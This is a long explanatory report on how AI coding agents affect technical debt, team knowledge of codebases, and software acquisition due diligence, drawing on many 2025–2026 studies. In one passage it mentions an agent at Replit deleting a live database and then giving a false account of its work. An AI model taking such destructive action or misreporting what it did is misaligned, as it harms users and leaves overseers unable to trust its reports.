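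### Chains of changes and the tests they break

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang et al., October 2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models and longer chains of changes. The researchers took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, starting once from the original developers' code and once from the code left by the agents' own earlier changes. The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

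Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later changes when they built on their own work. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. It was much wider under a stricter standard, which counts a change as a success only if every test from the earlier changes still passes too:

| Later changes | Number | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
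|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole disadvantage is in the middle row. Part of the 1.9% follows from the definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test must repair it without being asked to score at all. But these agents were also 7.6 points less likely to complete the new task itself. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from a piece of text. It split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which broke the function. On the next task, the agent found its own faulty method in the code and reused it. When it started from the developers' version, the same agent solved that task.

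Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' own. Agents that succeeded from both starting points used about the same amount of computing from each, with a median difference of 3%. The researchers conclude that the technical debt agents leave to later agents is mostly broken behaviour, and that badly structured code matters much less.

This is encouraging for companies because broken behaviour is easier to prevent than poor structure. The agents in the experiment never saw the tests they were failing. A company that keeps the tests from every past change and runs them all before each merge would catch such failures while the cause is still easy to find, but a vibe coder without tests would get no warning.

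Code can pass its tests and still cause failures later, however. In a task-scheduling project, an agent had to make the code work with Python 3. The developer had defined two missing names once for the whole file, but the agent repaired only the lines that its task exercised. The agent's version passed the tests for that change and the next one, but eight of ten tests failed after the project added code that relied on the shared definitions.

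The two experiments had different results for code that passes its tests. CodeThread included only agent code that passed the existing tests and still found a drop, while Pan and colleagues found none. The newer models may explain some of the difference, although Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The size of the work probably matters too. The typical change in the chains was 17 lines, in a project of about 1,700 lines, whereas CodeThread's clearest drops came on SWE-Bench Pro's long changes to professional codebases. The 647 cases were also probably easier, because the agent's earlier work had gone well in them. A company with a large, old product should expect results closer to CodeThread's until someone repeats the experiment on code like its own.

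For any combination of system and model, at most 24% of the chains stayed fully correct through all three changes. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a product receives far more than three changes in a month.

### What public repositories show

Studies of real projects cover longer periods but have less control over what they compare. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* follows 302,600 commits that carry the signature of one of five AI assistants, in 6,299 GitHub repositories. The researchers ran static analysis on the code just before and just after each commit, and found 484,366 new problems on the lines the commits had changed.

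Of the problems introduced, 89.3% were code smells, signs of poor structure that don't stop a program from working. Common ones were unused variables and blocks that catch every possible error, often without handling it. Another 6.0% were mistakes that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security problems. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problems, and these averaged about 17 each. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the tools were wrong about roughly one finding in seven.

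The researchers then looked for each problem in the latest version of its repository, and 22.7% of those they could track were still there. Age made little difference, with 22.8% of problems more than nine months old remaining, against 21.3% of those less than three months old. Developers seem to fix most problems early or not at all. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, the agent Devin wrote code that used a variable that did not exist, and a maintainer removed it 42 days later. The true survival rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted a problem as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

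#### What is missing without a human baseline

These figures can't show whether agents leave more debt than people do, because the researchers deliberately left out a human comparison. AI code not labelled as such would have made it unreliable. A rate of 22.7% would be good if human commits in the same projects left 40% of their problems in place, but poor if they left 10%. Earlier research found that smells in human-written code also often survive for a long time.

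The AI commits added 432,748 code smells, the most common type of debt, and removed slightly more, 439,817. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a study with a proper human comparison group, and it has no results yet. The researchers will use only fixes that developers made before 2021, when AI could not have written them. For each fix, they will restore the code to its earlier state, give an agent the same problem report, and compare the agent's repair with the developer's on measures such as complexity and duplication. They also plan to track how technical debt grows from release to release. The agents will run GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5. These models may have memorised some of the old fixes, as in Endor Labs' tests.

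#### Projects that adopted Cursor

Another way to get a baseline is to compare projects before and after they start using an agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 GitHub projects that had added settings files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not, to estimate how the adopters would have developed without Cursor.

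In the first month, the Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. Complexity still rose by about 9% after the researchers accounted for the size of the codebase, which suggests that the code Cursor produced was also harder to follow.

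He et al. also estimate that complexity slows later work. But by their figures, complexity would have to triple to cancel the initial gain in speed, and it rose by less than half. They think many developers grew frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that technical debt had already grown enough to cancel the gain. The study covers early versions of Cursor and open-source volunteers, who can drop a tool more easily than employees can.

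He and colleagues also question the measures. Researchers designed complexity scores for human-written code, and a structure that is hard for a person to read may not be hard for an agent. CodeThread's finding that such scores did not predict an agent's failures is consistent with this.

#### Duplicated functions

The debt in the tax-rounding example is duplication, which agents seem prone to. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues measured it in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project for building AI agents (*More Code, Less Reuse*, 2026). They converted each function into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared every new function with those already in the project. A pull request's score is the similarity of its closest match, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for an exact match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and humans' averaged 0.15.

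A score of 0.29 is low, so a typical agent request did not copy existing code. The gap came from requests with middling scores, where a new function partly repeats what an old one does, but in different code. Ordinary duplicate detectors compare text and miss such cases. This may be why He and colleagues, whose tool looks for repeated statements, found no significant rise in duplication after projects adopted Cursor. The evidence on this kind of duplication comes from one project.

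Reviewers did not seem bothered by agents' code. Across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, an automatic classifier rated comments on agents' code neutral or cheerful more often, and angry less often, than comments on people's code. The researchers did not check whether reviewers had noticed the duplication, so the data do not establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that reviewers overlook it because the code looks plausible.

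An agent may recommend duplicating code. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a developer who proposed putting a program's scoring rules into a single shared model. The AI assistant advised against this as over-engineering, and the developer followed the advice. The duplicated rules caused no problems while the program had only one way of grading, but once it needed another, every change had to be made in every copy.

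### When people inherit the code

All the experiments above measure how well agents maintain agent-written code. A company also needs to know how well its engineers would maintain it, but there is much less evidence on that. Patel and colleagues did not test this because they would have had to recruit a large number of developers.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports the closest test of this question, a preregistered controlled experiment. One group of developers added a feature to a program, some with AI assistants and some without. New developers were then randomly assigned one of the resulting versions to extend without AI. The first group worked faster with AI, with a median time saving of 30.7%. The second group took about as long with either version, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

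This is good news for code that developers write with AI help. We can infer little from it about vibe coding, because the developers used tools such as ChatGPT and code completion and remained in charge of what they wrote. Nobody has run the same experiment on code that an agent wrote alone and no one read. METR's maintainers rejected some working AI solutions for poor quality, but they only judged whether they would accept the code and never had to extend it.

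### Whether cheap rewriting cancels the debt

Every measure so far assumes that a company will keep and continue to change its code. Some engineers now question this, arguing that if an agent can write a new version in an afternoon, the company doesn't need to care how tangled the old one has become.

*Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) sets out the case for replacing code instead of maintaining it, a practice it calls regeneration. A company keeps the requirements, the tests, the rules for how the parts connect and the records of what happened in live use. When a requirement changes, agents write a new implementation from these, and the company checks it and discards the old code, which would also remove much of the old code's technical debt. The engineer Chad Fowler (a different person from Martin Fowler) argues that "When code is cheap to generate, preserving it at all costs becomes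 irrational."

In 1980 the computer scientist Meir Lehman wrote that programs change or decay until replacing them becomes cheaper than keeping them. Agents make replacement cheaper, so programs reach that point sooner, perhaps soon enough that replacement becomes routine.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* reports nearly equal numbers of code smells added and removed, which suggests that agents can also tidy code instead of replacing it. Treude cites an informal experiment in which an engineer cleaned up a 17,000-line file that agents had written. The same later change then needed 83% fewer input tokens, the units of text that a model reads and a user pays for. The experiment supports the optimists, because the clean-up was feasible and paid off quickly. It also suggests that structure still matters when no person reads the code, because agents use more tokens when the code is badly structured.

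#### Whether shortcuts still make sense

*Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), an economic model of when start-ups should take on technical debt, predicts that shortcuts become less worthwhile as code gets quicker to write. A shortcut's benefit is the time it saves over sound code, and it saves very little when both are quick to write.

Suppose the sound version of a feature takes ten days to build and the quick one takes four, but the quick one causes five days of extra work later. The shortcut saves six days and adds five, a net saving of one day. If agents build ten times faster, the versions take one day and 0.4 days, so the shortcut saves only 0.6 days. If the later work still takes five days, the shortcut loses 4.4 days overall. If agents also cut the later work to half a day, the shortcut still saves 0.1 days, and the technical debt matters no more than before.

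The dispute therefore depends on whether repairing code now takes as little work as writing it. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* argues that it does not, because keeping a growing set of functions consistent still takes work. But Pan and colleagues found that in small projects whose tests all passed, an agent's earlier changes did not make its next one harder.

#### Two replacements and what they required

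In one of two published attempts that Treude describes, agents replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of six-year-old code, with a single program in another language. The team ran the same tests against both systems. The agents had also written those tests, and the team had to throw away the first set because it checked nothing. The team could not have discarded the old code beforehand because that code, including its bugs, served as the specification.

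The other attempt is closer to true regeneration. A researcher deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from written records. All three versions passed the 37 checks. But the records were 805 lines long, 3.4 times the length of the module, and more than half of those lines were code for the checks. Someone has to keep those records correct. Treude quotes an engineer's warning that specifications precise enough for regeneration "start looking suspiciously like code". In that case, regeneration moves the maintenance work to the specifications instead of removing it.

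#### The safeguard nobody wrote down

Old code often contains lessons that are recorded nowhere else. Suppose the invoicing firm once charged some customers twice when their connection dropped, and an engineer added two lines that refuse a second identical payment within a minute, but nobody wrote a test or a note. An agent that regenerates the payment page from the requirements will leave those lines out, the new page will pass every check, and the double charges will return. Treude gives a similar example, and Cloudflare's vinext lacked some of the protections of Next.js for the same reason.

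Waseem and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in their own projects with 2025 tools. Regenerating one service changed how it logged users in. The services that depended on it still required the old method and refused access.

Treude uses criteria from the engineer Max Kanat-Alexander, who places software on a scale from disposable to durable by how much harm a failure would do, how many people and systems depend on it, and how much it would cost to rewrite and to maintain. Agents mainly reduce the cost of rewriting. They do much less to reduce the harm of a failure or the work of checking a replacement and moving customers' data into it.

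The invoicing firm could reasonably treat its spreadsheet export as disposable, because the export stores nothing, little depends on it, and a short list of tests describes what it should do. Before an agent replaces the payment page, though, somebody would have to go through the old code and its history and turn each safeguard into a test. The agent can help find the safeguards, but only someone who knows why they are there can say which ones the firm still needs.

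## What a team knows that its code does not record

Suppose the engineer who added the two lines against double payments leaves the invoicing firm. The lines keep working, but nobody left there can say why the limit is one minute or whether it would be safe to change it. The firm has lost some of its codebase knowledge, which is what people know about why the code is as it is and how to change it safely. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that this knowledge, rather than the code, was programmers' main product.

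### Naur's argument

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) calls this knowledge a "theory", in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has a theory of a program can say which part of the outside world each piece of code deals with, and why the code is written that way.

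A programmer who knows the product can see what a new request has in common with things the product already does. If an invoicing firm's customers ask for credit notes, that programmer may realise that a credit note is an invoice with a negative total, and add a few lines. A programmer who doesn't know the product may build a second set of pages beside the first. Both versions work, but the second makes the product harder to change.

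Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code written in a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B had to build a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Group A gave them its code with notes, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

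When group B sent over its plans for the additions, group A found that several major ones ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. Group B had proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Group B got the compiler it wanted, but other programmers in its organisation later took it over without group A's help. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

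In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when nobody can intelligently make a requested change. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it, but Naur considers it "strictly impossible" to rebuild it from documents alone. He would rather have a new team discard a dead program and solve the problem from scratch, which resembles the regeneration that Treude describes. But Naur's new team would gain a theory by writing the program, whereas people who have an agent write it may not gain one.

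A few cases from one person's experience can't support a claim as strong as "strictly impossible". Nobody compared group B with a similar team that worked without advice, and haste may have damaged the later compiler as much as lost knowledge did. Still, group B nearly made serious design mistakes despite being motivated and having excellent documents.

### Counting the people who know the code

Companies can't directly observe what their engineers know, so researchers estimate it from the record of who changed which file. The best-known estimate is the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a codebase without anyone who knows it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, first give each person a score for each file:

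`score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)`

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the person has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file counts as much as nearly seven changes. A person counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

Suppose Ana created the invoicing firm's export file and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it four times:

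```
Ana   3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 × ln(1 + 4)   = 5.51
Ben   3.293 + 0     + 0.164 × 4  − 0.321 × ln(1 + 10)  = 3.18
```

Ben's score is below 3.293 and only 58% of Ana's, so Ana is the file's only author.

The method then removes the author of the most files, then the next, and stops when fewer than half the files have an author left. Suppose Ana is the author of four of a product's ten files, and Ben and Chloe of three each. Six files still have an author after Ana is removed, but only three do after Ben is removed too, so the truck factor is two.

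Avelino and colleagues applied this method to 133 popular GitHub projects and found a truck factor of one or two in 65% of them. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. They also asked the projects' developers about the results. Among those who gave a clear answer, developers of 84% of the projects agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers, but developers of only 53% agreed at least partly that losing them would cause trouble.

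Many of the others said somebody else could take over. The main author of homebrew-cask had already left, and a developer there credited the project's survival to comprehensive documentation and colleagues ready to teach newcomers. PocketHub, an app that GitHub had stopped maintaining, was almost inactive after it lost its only author. Departures therefore don't always end a project, and good documents seem to help more than Naur thought.

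### What happens when people leave

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues treat a file as abandoned when people who have since left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines. In a project at the telecommunications company Avaya, departures left an average of 209 files abandoned per quarter. The researchers estimated that the worst 5% of quarters would average 797. That estimate extrapolates from only eight quarters, but it suggests that a company planning for average losses would be unprepared for a bad quarter.

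Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Linux and the Chromium browser. Most had many quarters with small knowledge losses and a few with very large ones. In seven of the eight, at least 25% of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. Actual losses were mostly smaller than in simulations that chose the departing developers at random, possibly because the most involved developers are less likely to leave. That may change when another company buys their firm.

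These counts measure exposure to loss, since an abandoned file does no harm if nobody needs to change it. A study by Audris Mockus comes closer to measuring damage. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011), a summary on the software research site Never Work in Theory, reports that customers were more likely to report defects in software from parts of a company that people had recently left. Newcomers had no such effect, perhaps because they start with simple tasks. Mockus adds that upheaval in the organisation is not the main cause of defects. A later replication using Google Chrome's code instead linked both departures and arrivals to fewer defects, after allowing for the number of people who shared each part of the code.

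Ownership has a more consistent link to quality in industrial software. *Don't Touch My Code!*, by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, compared who had worked on each component of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with its faults before release and its failures afterwards. Faults and failures both rose with the number of minor contributors, people who had each made under 5% of a component's changes. The share of the work done by a component's main owner was also linked to both. By contrast, *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research on open-source projects in which ownership added little to what other measures already predicted. All these studies are observational, so the link may arise because difficult code both attracts more contributors and contains more faults.

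### When a person only commits the file

Now suppose an agent wrote the invoicing firm's payment page. Ben described what it should do, committed the new file and four later changes from his own account, and read none of it. Nobody else has touched the file, so Ben's score is

3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 5 − 0 = 5.21

which is almost as high as Ana's score for a file she wrote herself. Suppose Ben and Chloe got all their files this way:

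| | Files in the record | Files the person understands |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 |
| Chloe | 3 | 0 |
| Truck factor | 2 | 0 |

The true truck factor is zero because, with only four of the ten files understood, the firm is already below half before anyone leaves.

Giving the agent its own account, as auditors would like, makes the record more accurate but doesn't fix the truck factor. The agent would be the author of six files, and removing it would leave only four with an author, for a truck factor of one. But the agent isn't an employee who holds the knowledge and might leave. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that when an agent's session ends, no colleague remains to ask about the change.

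Authorship measures also overlook people who learn code by reviewing it. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, argue that choosing reviewers with this learning in mind can spread knowledge through a team and reduce the effect of departures. If a company lets agents write its code and also stops reviewing it, its engineers no longer learn the code by either writing or reviewing it.

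One possible correction is to subtract AI-generated code from each developer's expertise score. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) simulates this on 24 popular GitHub projects. It uses a newer score that counts lines added, and credits part of each developer's lines to AI in 10% to 50% of that developer's files. The results changed measurably in most scenarios. Because the simulation assumes that people learn less from code they copy, it shows how sensitive the score is but can't show how much anyone knows.

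Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, a position paper by an independent researcher, argues that no such correction can work, because the record looks the same whether a person studied a file before merging it, skimmed it or never opened it. Wheeler wants companies to test understanding directly, for example by having engineers predict how the system will behave or find where a change belongs. The paper also predicts that teams with a healthy truck factor but poor scores on such tests will struggle to resolve incidents. Nobody has published a test of this prediction yet.

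### How much people learn from code that AI writes

How much a commit counts as evidence depends on how well people understand code they had an AI write. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on a related question, how well programmers learn a new tool. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

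The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The largest gap was in finding and explaining errors, the skill people most need when they check an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that results varied with how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Two others had the AI write the code but then asked it questions about the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so more curious people may have asked more questions. The result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and expects agents to have a stronger effect than the chat assistant did.

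Two later experiments tested whether people understood their own programs. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Both tools ran GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The students then answered questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

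The agent's users built better games than the chatbot group but scored much lower on the questions. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically averaged 62%, and those who approved each file separately averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. When everyone had to extend their game without an agent, the agent's users did only slightly better, although they started from better code. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that weaker understanding offset much of the advantage of starting from better code.

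Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java themselves and another with a chat assistant, Qwen3-32B. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen:

| Code | Errors found | Time per error (model estimate) |
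|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood the AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. Wheeler's claim that a commit no longer indicates understanding is therefore too strong, at least for people who work on the code with a chat assistant and test it. A commit is weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be, and weaker still if the person only approved an agent's work.

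The assistant also saved participants far more time than it added. They needed about 14.5 minutes to program with it and almost 25 without it, and took only half a minute longer to find errors when they had used it. But each program was a single function, and the test came in the same session. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. One who had checked the generated code only superficially said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

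#### Results that point the other way

Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 participants, which found no major difference in understanding between those who used AI and those who did not. Evidence from outside programming is mixed too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised 211 participants' later scores on tests without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains.

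AI therefore doesn't always reduce what people learn, but vibe coding is close to the worst case because the person accepts the code without asking about it. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students who built applications with agents read a median of 30% of the generated code before committing it. Of these students, 55% could not modify the code without the agent, but 52% still felt responsible for its defects.

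### Cognitive debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. No single person has to understand everything, but together the team must know enough to make changes safely. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt can build up while the code stays tidy. Teams had this problem long before AI, because people forget and leave. Agents may make it worse, because they let a team add code that no one has ever understood.

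*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), an analysis of software engineers' discussions, defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand to do its work. By this definition, the invoicing firm could have no cognitive debt for a spreadsheet export that it never needs to change, but a lot for its payment page. The engineers usually noticed the gap only when they had to change or explain the code.

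So far the idea has more support for individuals than for teams. The experiments tested people on small programs, minutes or days after they wrote them. Nobody has followed a company's team for a few years to see whether its understanding shrinks as agents write more of its code, or whether any loss of understanding leads to more failures.

### Whether agents can recover the knowledge

An agent can read a whole codebase, its history and its documents far faster than a new employee. If it could answer any question about them, a company would have less reason to keep that knowledge in people's heads. Some evidence supports this. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, for example, agents extended small projects without help from the original developers.

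Part of Naur's argument has also become weaker. Naur held that the ability to see how a new request resembles an existing feature can't be reduced to rules, and neither can the ability to recognise a face. That was a good reason to doubt that the programs of 1985, which followed hand-written rules, could have this ability. AI models learn such resemblances from examples, so the objection doesn't rule out a model forming something like a theory of a program. But Naur also argued that programmers know more than they record, and even a very capable reader can't find something that nobody wrote down.

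There is little direct evidence on how well agents explain unfamiliar codebases. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code, and warns that programmers who work with them often do too. A company that relies on an agent's explanation may therefore have nobody who can tell when it is wrong. Still, agents and better tools can help people rebuild some understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite a 16-person experiment in which an interface that showed an agent-written project as a graph drew participants' attention to how its parts were connected.

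The answers an agent can recover depend on where they are stored. For the two lines that refuse a second identical payment within a minute:

| Question | Where the answer is | Can an agent recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| What do the lines do? | The code | Usually |
| When did they arrive, and who added them? | The version history | Yes, if the history survives |
| Which complaint led to them? | A support ticket or commit message, if someone wrote one | Only if the record exists and the agent can reach it |
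| Why one minute and not five? | Perhaps only the engineer's memory | No, if nobody wrote it down |
| Did the firm try something else first? | Perhaps only the engineer's memory | No, if nobody wrote it down |

An agent would probably guess correctly that the lines prevent double charges. It could also suggest a sensible reason for the one-minute limit, such as how long a customer waits before trying again, but the real reason might be a rule at the firm's bank. A guess can read just like a recorded fact, so an engineer should ask the agent to show the ticket, message or line of code behind each explanation. Even a real document may be out of date, like the internal wiki page behind one of Amazon's incidents.

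Agent-written code could be better documented than human-written code. People rarely write down their reasoning as they program, but a company can save an agent's whole session, including the requests, the alternatives it considered and the errors it met. The saved session would still need checking, because an agent's account of its own work can be false, as Replit's was after it deleted the live database. It would also contain only the reasons that came up in the conversation. If Ben knew about the bank's rule but only asked for a one-minute limit, the session would record the number without the reason.

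Before an engineer leaves, the firm could have an agent list the lines in that engineer's files whose purpose it can't trace to any ticket, test or note, and then ask the engineer to explain them.

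## How team knowledge affects the price and terms of an acquisition

Suppose a larger company offers to buy the invoicing firm. The buyer will have to keep the product running and change it for years, perhaps without the people who built it, so it cares how well Ana, Ben and Chloe understand the code. Their understanding does not appear in the accounts. The buyer has to assess it during due diligence and allow for what it finds in the price or the contract.

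### What the buyer pays for

The buyer of a software company gets its customers, the code they use, the legal rights to that code and the employees. The customers pay under contracts that usually renew, and the rights let the buyer change and sell the code without anyone else objecting. But the employees may resign the day after the sale.

Buyers rarely price a team's knowledge of the codebase separately. In an ordinary deal they multiply the company's earnings by some number, while a buyer that mainly wants the staff may offer a sum per employee, according to National Law Review. If an invoicing firm earns $4 million a year and similar firms sell for ten times their earnings (both figures are invented), the starting price is $40 million. A buyer who sets the price this way already assumes somebody can keep the product working and improve it. Good codebase knowledge therefore seldom adds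 to the price, but a buyer who finds it missing has a reason to offer less.

A large codebase used to reassure buyers, because a competitor would have needed years to write as much. Erik Oltmans, who leads technology due diligence at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says this protection "has become irrelevant", even for products that took 100 or 1,000 person-years to build. In Software Improvement Group's *AI and private equity* (2026), he says the lasting advantage is knowledge of the customers' industry.

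Some buyers now test how easily a rival could copy a product. The consultancy Bain built a prototype for an investor that wanted to buy a healthcare company, without access to that company's code. The investor concluded that competitors could challenge the technology more easily than it had thought. Bain reached the opposite conclusion about a maker of specialist workflow software, because customers had built their routines around the product and would find it hard to leave. EY-Parthenon, Software Improvement Group and Bain all sell advice to buyers, so they benefit if buyers think the old signs of value are no longer reliable.

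### The inspection, step by step

According to Transaction Advisors, which writes for companies' deal teams, a quick review of the code takes about two weeks, a standard one two to four weeks, and a thorough one four to eight. A thorough review of the invoicing firm might go like this:

1. The two companies agree what the reviewers may see. Sellers are often cautious, because the buyer may be a competitor and the deal may fall through.
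2. Scanners list every outside package in the product, with its licence. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a program to publish its source code, so one such package in the firm's phone app could be a serious problem.
3. Security specialists look for flaws and leaked passwords, and read the firm's SOC 2 report.
4. Reviewers read samples of the code and its documents. They judge how hard it is to change and whether it could serve many more customers.
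5. The buyer's engineers question the seller's engineers about the design and past failures.
6. Lawyers and finance staff turn the findings into deductions and contract terms.

Most buyers care more about intellectual property and security than about the engineering team. At a 2025 conference, Transaction Advisors asked corporate deal teams why they inspect code. Of those polled, 51% cited intellectual property and open-source risks, 29% cited security, and 10% cited evaluating the engineers.

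Conference participants also said that engineers learned far more from one another when the dealmakers stayed out of the room, because dealmakers turned the conversation to money and contracts. Transaction Advisors recommends an AI review of the code followed by a human one, since AI tools may miss the business rules or the purpose of earlier changes. The seller's engineers can explain these if they know them.

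### What buyers ask about AI-written code

saas.group, which buys software businesses, has published a list of what it and other buyers now check. It gains if sellers keep good records and accept lower prices for bad ones, so its account is partly a negotiating position. It asks sellers what share of the code AI wrote, and what share a person who understood it has reviewed. Software Improvement Group would also ask how the seller keeps track of AI use. It reports that only a minority of organisations can say with confidence where their AI-written code is.

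| Question | Evidence a seller can offer | Weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What share did AI write? | Agents' signatures on commits, saved sessions | Some tools leave no signature, and developers can remove them |
| Who reviewed it? | Approvals on pull requests | A careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one |
| Who can explain it? | Engineers explain features and past failures without AI | The buyer can test only a few parts of the product |

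The hardest answer to fake is the one to the last question, which saas.group phrases as "Can your team debug production without asking the AI?" saas.group also expects buyers to ask about past incidents and how long they took to resolve. Commit history is less reliable evidence of what a team knows. saas.group contrasts 10,000 lines that arrive in one commit at two in the morning with a steady series of reviewed changes. But an agent can also produce a steady series of tidy changes, as Willison found with his own projects.

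At the invoicing firm, the record would name Ben as the author of the payment page. A reviewer could ask him what happens if a customer's connection drops halfway through a payment, then check his answer on a test copy. Wheeler proposed tests like this for a company's own staff, and they would suit a buyer just as well. The buyer could also undo a change from last year, have one of its own engineers redo it with an agent, and see how often that engineer needs help from the seller's team.

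saas.group doesn't treat a high share of AI-written code as disqualifying. In its view, a buyer can estimate the risk of a product that is 80% AI-written but reviewed, tested and documented. A buyer can't do this for one that is 30% AI-written with no record of what anyone checked.

### How the findings change the price

A buyer can deduct the cost of particular repairs if there are good records, but otherwise tends to lower the overall price. FE International, which brokers sales of online businesses, estimates that AI-related technical and compliance risks can reduce the earnings multiple by 15% to 30%, according to saas.group.

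Suppose two firms each earn $4 million a year, and a buyer is initially willing to pay ten times earnings, or $40 million, for either one. Firm A has a list of the code nobody reviewed. The buyer's engineers estimate that checking and repairing it will cost $2 million, so the buyer pays $38 million. Firm B has no such list, so the buyer pays only eight times earnings, or $32 million. Firm B's code may be no worse than firm A's, but the firm sells for $6 million less because it lacks the list.

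There is little evidence of how often this happens. saas.group cites a finding by Bain that one in five corporate dealmakers walked away from a deal because of AI-related risk. In Bain's guidance to buyers, however, the risk is mainly that AI will undermine the target's business, for example by replacing a translation service. The finding is therefore poor evidence that buyers reject a company over how it wrote its code.

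#### Promises and money held back

Some flaws will surface only after the sale, so the contract contains promises by the seller, called representations and warranties, such as a promise that the software has no serious security flaws. If a promise is false, the seller must compensate the buyer. The buyer can hold back part of the price for an agreed period to make sure there is money to collect. Contracts usually set a minimum loss before the buyer can claim and a maximum amount the buyer can claim.

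Suppose the buyer of the invoicing firm holds back $4 million for 18 months and agrees to bear the first $200,000 of any loss. A year later, an attacker exploits the payment page that accepts the amount sent by the browser without checking it, and the buyer loses $1 million. It recovers $800,000 from the money it held back.

Sellers often limit a promise to what they know, as in "To the seller's knowledge, the software has no serious flaws." That promise is useful from a team that has read its code but nearly worthless from a team that has read none of it, because a seller who knows of no flaws has told the truth even if the software has serious ones. The buyer of a vibe-coded product should therefore ask for a promise without that limit, or for wording that covers what the seller would have found by reviewing the code.

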